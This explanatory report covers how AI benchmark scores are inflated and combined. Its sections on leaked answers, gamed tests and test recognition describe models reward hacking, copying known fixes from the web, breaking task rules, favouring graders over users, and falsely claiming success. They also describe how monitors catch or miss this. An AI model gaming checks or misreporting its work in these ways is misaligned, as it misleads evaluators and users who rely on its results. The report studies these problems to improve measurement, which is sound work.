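OpenAI wants evaluators to use the same settings as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, since those are closest to how people use its models. OpenAI benefits from this advice, but it is right that a customer has no reason to switch off a feature that comes with the model.

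The case for using the best setup is strongest when evaluators want to know whether a model is dangerous. A low score from a poor scaffold would be falsely reassuring, because users may try many approaches and a thief could modify a stolen model. In its 2024 guidelines, METR tells evaluators to use the best-performing version they have. It also distinguishes failures that a small, general fix would remove, such as a scaffold that cuts off the instructions, from failures of ability, such as wrong reasoning about a technical concept. Under these guidelines, evaluators should fix the first kind even during the final test. They should try to overcome failures of ability only on separate practice tasks, and count any that remain in the final test. METR described these rules as informed guesses that it had not tested experimentally.

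Nobody knows when they have found the best setup for a model, because another week of work might raise the score again. A developer also usually knows better than an outsider how to get the most from its own model. Two "best" scores may therefore reflect very different amounts of effort.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, has proposed a rule for which adjustments are fair. He rejects scaffolds that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. He concedes that models may then run under unequal conditions, but finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. The rule would allow both settings that OpenAI switched on and exclude the hand-built scaffold used in the Duke tests.

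ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of score, with labels. This costs more, but it shows readers whether a ranking changes with the setup, as the ranking of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra does. Starace recommends that other evaluators try at least one alternative scaffold, which would reveal a score that depends heavily on the scaffold before anyone uses it in a comparison.

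## Leaked answers and gamed tests

A model can score higher than its ability justifies in three ways. It may have learned the answers in training (contamination), it may find them during the test, or it may satisfy the grader without doing the task (reward hacking). Each needs a different remedy. Cutting off internet access stops a model from looking up a bug fix, but *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can't stop the model from remembering one.

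### Answers learned in training

The most direct way to detect contamination is an overlap search, in which a program looks through the training data for long passages that also appear in the test. Few companies share their training data, so usually only the developer can do this. The search also misses translated or reworded copies.

Outsiders can ask the model to reproduce a task, as OpenAI did in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. A simpler method is to hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the missing part correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on older benchmarks, which suggests that they had seen some of the older questions. They still guessed correctly on some of the new ones,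 perhaps because the answer options followed a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model has seen the question.

The evidence is stronger when a model writes out a test question that was not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports such cases from base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave four of these models a few solved examples and one test question, and let them keep writing after the answer. Some went on to write other questions from the same test, in the original order and with the correct answers. One copied a spelling mistake from HumanEval. A question counted as leaked only if its full text, any answer options and the answer all matched the original.

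Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 85% of the science quiz OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%, 0% and under 1%. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6 points and from first place to last. Xiaomi's MiMo lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 and Tencent's lost 1.3.

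This correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.7%, which can't reflect its real ability. However, the method misses questions that a model remembers but doesn't recite. The leaks were concentrated in a few tests. None of the four models reproduced any question from MATH-500, a selection of competition problems.

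Testers can also compare a model's scores on tasks published before and after its training cutoff, the date on which its training data ends. LiveCodeBench allows this because it collects dated coding problems. A lower score on the later tasks suggests contamination, but those tasks may simply be harder. The evidence is much stronger if several models have different cutoffs and each model's scores drop at its own cutoff.

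The remaining method is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K with a test called GSM1k. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops. The frontier models of the time showed little or no overfitting, and even the worst-affected families could solve many of the new problems.

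A newer test of this kind, MaxxBench (Lo and Lo, 2026), changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than GSM1k's but harder to interpret. The two models come from different companies and lost similar amounts, which would also happen if the changes had made the tasks harder.

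Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) found more specific evidence against Kimi K3.1 Pro. In 23% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, it stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests, which its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the old one. In the repeat study, one task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges, and the model listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. When the researchers asked for a list of the instructions, K3.1 Pro included apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on six. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain that increase, although a musician might guess the vocal ranges. It is not known how many points the rules added to K3.1 Pro's score.

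Exposure to a test doesn't always raise the score by much. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models on data that included copies of the MATH test. A single copy lowered a model's error below what the researchers estimated was possible with unlimited computing power and data that didn't include the test. Further training on fresh data weakened the effect. The largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so these effects may differ in size in frontier models.

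Contamination has clearly inflated some scores on old public tests, by as much as 17 points on average for ERNIE. Neither these studies nor OpenAI's audit gives a comparable figure for the leading closed models.

### What it costs to protect a test

The obvious protection is to keep the questions private. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in many languages, has a public leaderboard but publishes only sample questions that are not part of the test. The drawback is that outsiders can't reproduce the results or spot faulty questions. Most of FrontierMath is unpublished, and its errors became known only after a year and a half. A private test can also leak through use, because a tester who runs a model on a company's servers sends it the questions. When METR tests open models on its private tasks, it uses an outside host only if the host agrees not to keep the data.

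Fresh questions are safe only until they enter the training data of newer models, so someone has to keep producing and checking new ones.

A canary string is a random string of characters that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Developers can use it to filter those files out of their training data, and a model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on those files. The string is easy to add, but it works only if developers do the filtering, and copies of the questions on other websites often lack it.

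Public tests also take a lot of work to maintain. Scale AI hired 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours checking the 200 SWE-bench Pro tasks that its last two audits had flagged.

### Answers found during the test

In early 2026 IQuest-Coder, a coding model with 40 billion parameters, appeared to beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that a developer then found the projects' complete change histories in the test environment, including changes made after each bug report. The model had used the fixes recorded there. When IQuest-Coder's makers repeated the test in a corrected environment, the score fell from 81.4% to 76.2%, according to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*.

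The same fault affected SWE-bench Pro. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how a model in training at their company, Poolside, gained 20% over a weekend and reached about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. Its other test results hadn't improved, so they suspected a leak and found one in the project histories. Epoch AI says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that in its own runs it deletes the part of each project's history that follows the bug report and blocks internet access.

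The public web is an even larger source of answers. In June 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor published an audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that the model retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs, mostly from the web. When Cursor removed the histories and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

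These figures imply that Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix for about 400 tasks but lost only about 100 successes when it couldn't retrieve fixes. It could probably have solved three quarters of those 400 anyway, by working out the fix or remembering it. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern at Scale AI. A frontier model had succeeded on 351 tasks by copying solutions from GitHub, and it still solved 237 of them once GitHub was blocked. The 114 lost successes amount to about 16 percentage points on the full set of 731 tasks.

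Cursor ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages:

| Model | Standard setup | Restricted setup | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
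| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.6 moves from last place to third, and Composer 2.5 from third to last. Cursor prefers its own private benchmark, so it has an interest in showing that public ones are unreliable. But Cursor's own model, Composer, lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, more than any other model in the study. The gaps also depend on the prompt, since models tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

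Even when models are restricted from looking up answers, the original SWE-bench Pro is a flawed measure of their ability, because the tests for many of its tasks require something the instructions don't mention. The real fix reveals these hidden requirements, so some of the points a model gains by looking it up are for tasks it had little chance of solving otherwise. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of Scale's second version, which has 391 repaired tasks and blocks the internet. The restrictions alone would have lowered scores, but the repairs raised them by more.

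Models also seem to look up answers much less often in some settings. With internet access, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 5% of its runs on the repaired tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, found that a model retrieved solutions in 4.3% of its runs on training tasks. Those runs succeeded about 12 percentage points more often than the average run, which would raise the overall success rate by about half a point.

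Tests of web research have to allow internet access. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent on six medical benchmarks. They distinguished pages that only identify the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. Only the last kind consistently helped the agent. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, it found pages with both the question and the answer for about a quarter of the questions. It scored 87% overall and about 85% on the other questions, a figure calculated from the published results.

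Even a high leak rate may barely change a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical test, MedQA. It scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so the leaks had little room to raise its score. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4% across their benchmarks. Testers can block pages known to contain answers, but Epoch AI notes that the blocklist needs constant updating.

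### Satisfying the grader without doing the task

Rates of reward hacking vary widely between tests. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an early version of OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's large collection of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of these o3 did it in every run. The model could read RE-Bench's whole scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. RE-Bench's tasks are also harder. A year later, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted reward hacking in about 80% of its runs on an early version of MirrorCode (Rogero, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026).

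Attempts to cheat don't always succeed. The UK government's AI institute, AISI, gave five models cybersecurity tasks in which they had to find a hidden code without leaving the permitted part of the system. All five sometimes broke the rules, for instance by searching the web for solutions or attacking the wrong computer. The Decoder reports that the share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that staff read the transcripts by hand and know of no successful cheating in the results they publish. The rates therefore measure how often the models tried to cheat, not how much cheating inflated their scores.

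Reward hacking has a small measured effect on public leaderboards. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) replayed 142 successful runs from eight Terminal-Bench 2 entries and confirmed four as reward hacks (2.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7%). The same researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 look for ways to pass newer benchmarks with wrong solutions. It succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks from the repaired SWE-bench Pro, but on only two of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1. Many tasks can therefore be reward hacked, even if models rarely do so in ordinary runs.

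It isn't clear whether more capable models game tests more often. Cursor found that newer models looked up more answers, except for GPT models. AISI saw no clear trend, and on one benchmark that Rogero cites, more capable models did less reward hacking.

METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide their scores. No single method finds every case. In a 2025 comparison, checking for unusually high scores found three reward-hacked runs and a language model found four, but only two runs were on both lists.

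Reviewers can easily miss cheating because the transcripts are so long. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) collects 169 research runs with reward hacking, most of it planted by the researchers. The median transcript has 264 commands, of which only one is a hack. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that a language model was very good at catching unambiguous cases and that extra hidden tests added little. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) used a language model to score 1,300 long coding runs for suspicion from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for a first suspicious step and at least 0.85 for a deliberate bypass in the finished work. Asking the tested model about its own behavior is much less reliable. In AISI's experiments, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

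Telling a model not to cheat has had mixed results. On one METR task, o3 planned to reward hack in 80% of 20 runs with the original prompt, and in 80% again when METR added "Please do not cheat." In newer experiments for *Aligning Autoresearch*, agents rarely reward hacked when the instructions prohibited it. Both the models and the tasks were different, so these results don't show which explains the difference.

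Rescoring usually changes little when few runs are affected, but it greatly changed the result of METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remain for several of the long tasks that matter most.

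The lowest figure is the safest of the three, but it may be too low, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it properly. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, so the 270-hour figure seems to be mostly a result of cheating.

A wrong solution can also pass without any attempt to deceive the grader. *SWE-ABS* (2026) introduced stricter tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The success rates of the top five agents dropped by 14.6 points on average, and all of the top 30 changed rank. Some of the new tests may be too strict, as some of the old ones were. Still, on ordinary coding benchmarks, unintentional errors that weak tests miss seem to inflate scores more than deliberate reward hacking does.

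### When a model recognises a test

Developers train models on large numbers of automatically graded tasks. METR suggests that its tests are more like these tasks than like the training that teaches a model to follow a user's wishes. A model that treats a task as a test may therefore focus on what the grader will check. It may also be more careful than in normal use, or search for an answer on the assumption that one must exist.

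Cursor saw the last of these in a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, but the test machine had a newer version of jq in which it was already fixed. The agent concluded that someone had solved the problem, so it went looking for the solution.

LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes a broader pattern in 2,544 runs on biology tasks. Kimi K3 kept referring to a "grader", even when there was none, and spent much of its reasoning on what the test's author might want. It performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all of these tests, although its coding scores were close to those of much stronger models. That gap might come from training aimed at coding tests, but Kimi K3 could equally be worse at biology.

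Some experimental evidence supports the idea that models learn to please graders. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, in which o3 favoured the grader over the user when the two wanted different things. This tendency grew stronger as o3's training progressed.

METR also told o3 that its work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. The model still planned to reward hack in 14 of 20 runs, compared with 16 under the original prompt. It may have realised the story was invented, but similar behaviour occurs in real use. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, searched transcripts of real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken checks, and judged nearly 2% of the sessions to be severe cases, according to Rogero.

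None of these studies measured how much recognizing a test raises or lowers a model's score. That would require two equally difficult versions of the same tasks, one that the model takes for a test and one that it takes for ordinary work. The second version becomes harder to write as models get better at recognizing tests.

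## Combining many tests into one ranking

Buyers and journalists usually want one number per model. The simplest is the average of a model's benchmark scores, but averages are comparable only if all the models were tested on the same benchmarks. Few were, because evaluators retire saturated benchmarks and do not run every new one on older models, such as those from 2023.

In this example with invented numbers, two models have only one test in common:

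| Test | Difficulty | Model A (ability 150) | Model B (ability 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 140 | 73% | not taken |
| Medium | 150 | 50% | 73% |
| Hard | 170 | not taken | 27% |
| Average | | 62% | 50% |

A has the higher average, although B beat it by 23 points on the test they both took. B's average is lower only because B took the hard test and A didn't.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

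The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the tests that models share to estimate how hard the other tests are. Epoch AI compares models to chess players with ratings, and benchmarks to chess puzzles that have ratings too. The statistics come from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

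expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The invented scores above follow this formula with a slope of 0.1 for every test. For a score s, the logarithm of the odds, ln(s/(1−s)), equals α(C − D). On the medium test this is 1 for model B and 0 for model A, and dividing the difference by the slope puts B 10 points ahead of A. B's log odds on the hard test are −1, two lower than on the medium test, so the hard test is 20 points harder. The formula can also estimate the scores missing from the table, which are 88% for B on the easy test and 12% for A on the hard one. Including them makes the averages 63% for B and 45% for A.

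Real benchmarks have different slopes. Epoch AI puts the difficulty of both WeirdML and ARC-AGI at 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

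Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by choosing the values that best fit the scores. It doesn't use release dates, developers' names or computing power.

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and before combining the scores, the group rescales them so that random guessing counts as zero. A score of 80% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing earns 25%, becomes 73%. Epoch AI also raises scores on benchmarks with a known error rate, such as the first version of FrontierMath, to make up for the faulty questions.

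If a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example from different effort settings, the index uses the highest. This suits the purpose of the index, which is to measure the upper end of a model's ability. But it can combine results from settings that no user would have on at the same time. It also favours models that testers have run more often, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck.

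The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet always scores 130 and GPT-5 always scores 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress at that rate.

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a step from 100 to 110 on the index is, in theory, as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. A different curve would probably preserve most of the ranking but change the gaps between models, so the index is better evidence of which model is ahead than of how much progress has sped up. Other measures use different scales. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

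### Why a published score can move

*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By October 23, Astra was at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Mantell and Stewart don't explain the increases, which could have several causes given how the index is calculated.

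A model's score can change when new test results come in for that model or for others. If several weaker models turn out to do well on a benchmark, its estimated difficulty falls, and every model that did well on it gets less credit. Epoch AI also fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 20 points apart, so new data can move the rest of the scale. If new data put those two models 5% closer together than before, Epoch AI would stretch the scale to restore the 20-point gap, and a model at 166 would rise to about 168 without any new results of its own.

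ECI scores from different months are therefore not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 169, and Gemini 4 Argon had 166. At the recent pace, the rise from 169 to 174 equals about four months of progress.

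### What the overall score hides

Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points on the overall index. It set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A software company choosing by the overall index would therefore have picked the weaker model for its work.

To calculate these subject scores, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each model's ability using only the benchmarks in one subject (*Domain-specific ECI*). A mathematics score of 170 means that Astra did as well on mathematics tests as a model with an overall score of 170 would be expected to do. The score compares Astra with other AI models, not with people.

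Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found Claude's strength in coding in most of its generations. It also found that the weakness in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. GPT's relative weakness in coding also appears outside Epoch AI's data, on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering.

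The subject scores can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in coding, because the method makes both rise at the same overall pace as the general index. A model needs results on only two benchmarks in a subject to get a score, although Epoch AI now requires it to score between 5% and 95% on both. Cybersecurity has its own index, with 34 extra benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some of its scores come from only a few tests.

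A single overall number makes little sense unless models that do well in one subject also tend to do well in others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks in different subjects and 0.79 for those in the same subject. These figures support the idea of a general ability, but the correlations are probably lower for today's best models alone, because the data include models released years apart and almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. Among models released in the same month, differences between subjects matter much more.

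### What the intervals cover

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval with each score. If the method's assumptions hold, there is a 90% chance that the model's ability lies inside the interval.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
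| GPT-5 | 150.0 | none |

Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score, so it has no interval even though its ability isn't known exactly. The other intervals describe each model's position relative to GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is one reason they are narrow for GPT-5.1 and much wider for the models at the top.

The first four models in the table are too close to rank with any confidence. Astra originally led Fable 5.1 by two points, but scores for models at that level usually have intervals of a little over three points on each side. If both scores had intervals that wide and their errors were independent, the chance that Astra was really ahead would be about three in four. The true chance may be higher, because some errors, such as a mistake in stretching the scale, move both scores together and barely change the gap.

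These intervals don't account for the possibility that a developer trained on the test questions, a poor scaffold held a model back, or the 59 benchmarks are the wrong ones. If a family of models is unusually good at the kind of task that benchmark makers like to write, adding more benchmarks of that kind will narrow its interval around a score that is too high.

### Developers' own figures in the index

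Of the 59 benchmarks, Epoch AI runs 13 itself and takes the results of 32 from outside leaderboards. For the remaining 14, it relies on scores that developers reported. Developers can leave out bad results, and Epoch AI acknowledges that using their reports alone could bias the index. It responds that it and the independent leaderboards publish all results, good or bad.

This is a reasonable defence for the newest models. Thirteen of the 14 are old tests of language, knowledge and school-level reasoning, such as GSM8K and MMLU, and the other is the cybersecurity test Cybench. Current models score close to 100% on most of the old tests, where the curve is nearly flat, so an inflated figure hardly affects their rating. Inflated figures can distort the scores of models from 2023 more, along with any long trend that starts with those models.

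An outside leaderboard can have a conflict of interest too. FrontierCode, one of the 32, belongs to Cognition, which sells one of the models it ranks. Independent testing also doesn't correct for developers training their models to do well on the tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of models with downloadable weights do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind.

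### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis avoids missing scores by running the same tests on every model itself, with consistent prompts and settings. Its Intelligence Index can therefore be a simple weighted average. Version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
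| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

AA-Briefcase consists of office projects that would take several weeks, and HLE-Diamond consists of difficult academic questions. AA-Omniscience contains 3,000 factual questions, and a third of its weight depends on how well a model avoids making up answers.

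The main criticism is that somebody has to choose the weights, and no measurement can determine them. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 overall but 40.6 on knowledge work and 13.0 on science. If knowledge work counted for 70% and the other categories for 10% each, its total would be about 35. Kan and colleagues chose very different priorities for GDPx. They left out government and real estate and included chip design and quantitative trading, because they expect AI to matter most in fields like the last two.

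A test's official weight can also differ from its actual effect on the ranking. If the leading models all score between 90% and 92% on a test worth 15% of the combined score, that test can separate them by at most 0.3 points. A test worth 10% can separate them by up to 4 points if their scores on it range from 20% to 60%.

Artificial Analysis replies that every metric has limitations, but that it is confident its index is more useful than any other single summary. A better answer is that it also publishes the weights and the result of each test, so readers with other priorities can calculate their own total.

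The two indices don't always agree. In September, the ECI ranked Astra above Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 led by 66 to 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, an article by the software vendor MindStudio. Astra's made-up answers may be part of the reason. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate was still 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. This rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should admit that it doesn't know.

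*Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 led the index in November with 65, while its closest competitors had 62. Fable 5.1 had earlier scored 66, but the index has changed since then, so the lower score does not indicate a decline. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, came out only in October. The number of tasks in each test can be used to estimate a rough margin of error. If every score were near 50%, where chance has the largest effect, the eight tests other than AA-Briefcase would give the index a standard error of about 1.5 points, or a 95% margin of about three points on each side. Fable 5.2's three-point lead is therefore modest, though a task-by-task comparison might show that it is more reliable than this estimate suggests.

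### Arena ratings

Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer before seeing the names. The ratings work like those in chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance. As in the ECI, two models can be ranked without being compared directly, as long as both have been compared with some of the same other models. Epoch AI leaves such ratings out of the ECI because the ECI's formula needs scores between 0 and 100%.

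Critics object that voters reward answers that look good. Long answers with headings and bold text tend to win, and few voters check a proof or run a program before voting. Developers can tune a model to these tastes, as Meta did in 2025 with a conversational version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released. Arena adjusts for length and formatting by estimating how the vote would have gone if the two answers had been alike in both. Flattery and confident mistakes that nobody notices are harder to correct for. But the requests come from real users and keep changing, so a model can't simply memorise the answers.

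More votes make the ratings more precise but don't remove this bias. With 10,000 votes between two equally popular models, the 95% margin on the difference in their ratings is about seven points. This margin shows how reliably the site has measured its visitors' preferences, but not whether the answers they preferred were correct.

AA-Briefcase also uses paired comparisons, but its judges are AI models and it rates analysis and presentation separately. Astra's combined rating was about 90 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's, which corresponds to winning 63% of comparisons. Astra rated higher on analysis but lower on presentation, a difference that a single vote per pair of answers would not have shown.

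### Using more than one model

Using different models for different tasks can give better results than using the top-ranked model for everything. Gemini has the highest average, 61.5%, on the four multi-step tests where the order of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models changed. Using Claude for the desktop tasks, GPT for the scientific computing and Gemini for the rest would raise the average to 63.8%.

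Choosing between the models question by question could gain much more, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. In the earlier example, model A answered 158 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly and model B answered 146. If B got 29 of A's 40 failures right, always picking the correct answer when either model gave one would score 187, or 94%, compared with 80% for A alone. If B got only eight of them right, the score would be 166, or 84%.

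A perfect chooser of this kind also makes lucky guesses look like ability. Two models that guess at random among four options will each score 25%, but at least one of them will be right 44% of the time. Testers can check how much of a gain is real by using one set of attempts to decide which model gets which question, and then scoring a fresh set.

Combining models can also save money. Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, and O'Shei recommends using such models only when cheaper ones get stuck. If a cheaper model cost $1 per task and solved 60% of the tasks, sending only its failures to Fable 5.2 would cut the average cost to about $11.60 per task. The saving depends on recognising the cheaper model's failures, which is easier for code with reliable tests than for a legal memo.

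## How developers' scores compare with independent ones

Most people first see a new model's scores in the table its developer publishes at launch. A common rule of thumb is that independent scores are 5 to 20 points lower, and the software vendor MindStudio calls this pattern consistent. Testing the rule requires comparing developers' scores with independent ones for the same models on the same benchmarks.

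### Paired scores

Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, with scores from its own runs. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. Its runs use the default temperature, no system prompt and a request to reason step by step. Developers often don't publish their prompts or temperatures.

The last column shows the smallest difference that Epoch AI's method counts as significant, which is 1.96 times the standard error of Epoch AI's own score.

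| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 6.3 |
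| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 5.3 |

None of the differences between the reported scores and Epoch AI's is significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare. The Mistral figure is another evaluator's result, which Mistral endorsed without publishing a score of its own. Six of the other seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch AI measured, and the average difference for all seven is 1.1 points. If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least six of seven scores would be too high about one time in 16.

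An exaggeration of three points could also easily pass as noise in this test, because Epoch AI's standard errors of 2 to 3 points are probably too large for the comparison. They allow for chance in which questions the benchmark contains, but both sides presumably used the same 198 questions, so that chance can't explain a difference between their scores. The comparison rules out only large exaggeration by these developers on this benchmark, for models from 2025 or earlier.

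Larger gaps have occurred on the same test. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3. Epoch AI believes different settings caused the gap but can't say which ones. That model is missing from the table because Anthropic had a better one by the time of the comparison.

In SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue, a fellow in the SPAR research programme, looked for pairs of developer-reported and independent scores on many benchmarks. He collected 2,315 developer-reported scores from LLM Stats, 5,031 independent scores from Artificial Analysis and 353 scores of both kinds from Epoch AI. These sources often use different names for the same model or benchmark, so he used a language model to match the names. Only 194 pairs passed the checks, which left roughly 95% of the about 7,700 scores without a usable match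 in another source.

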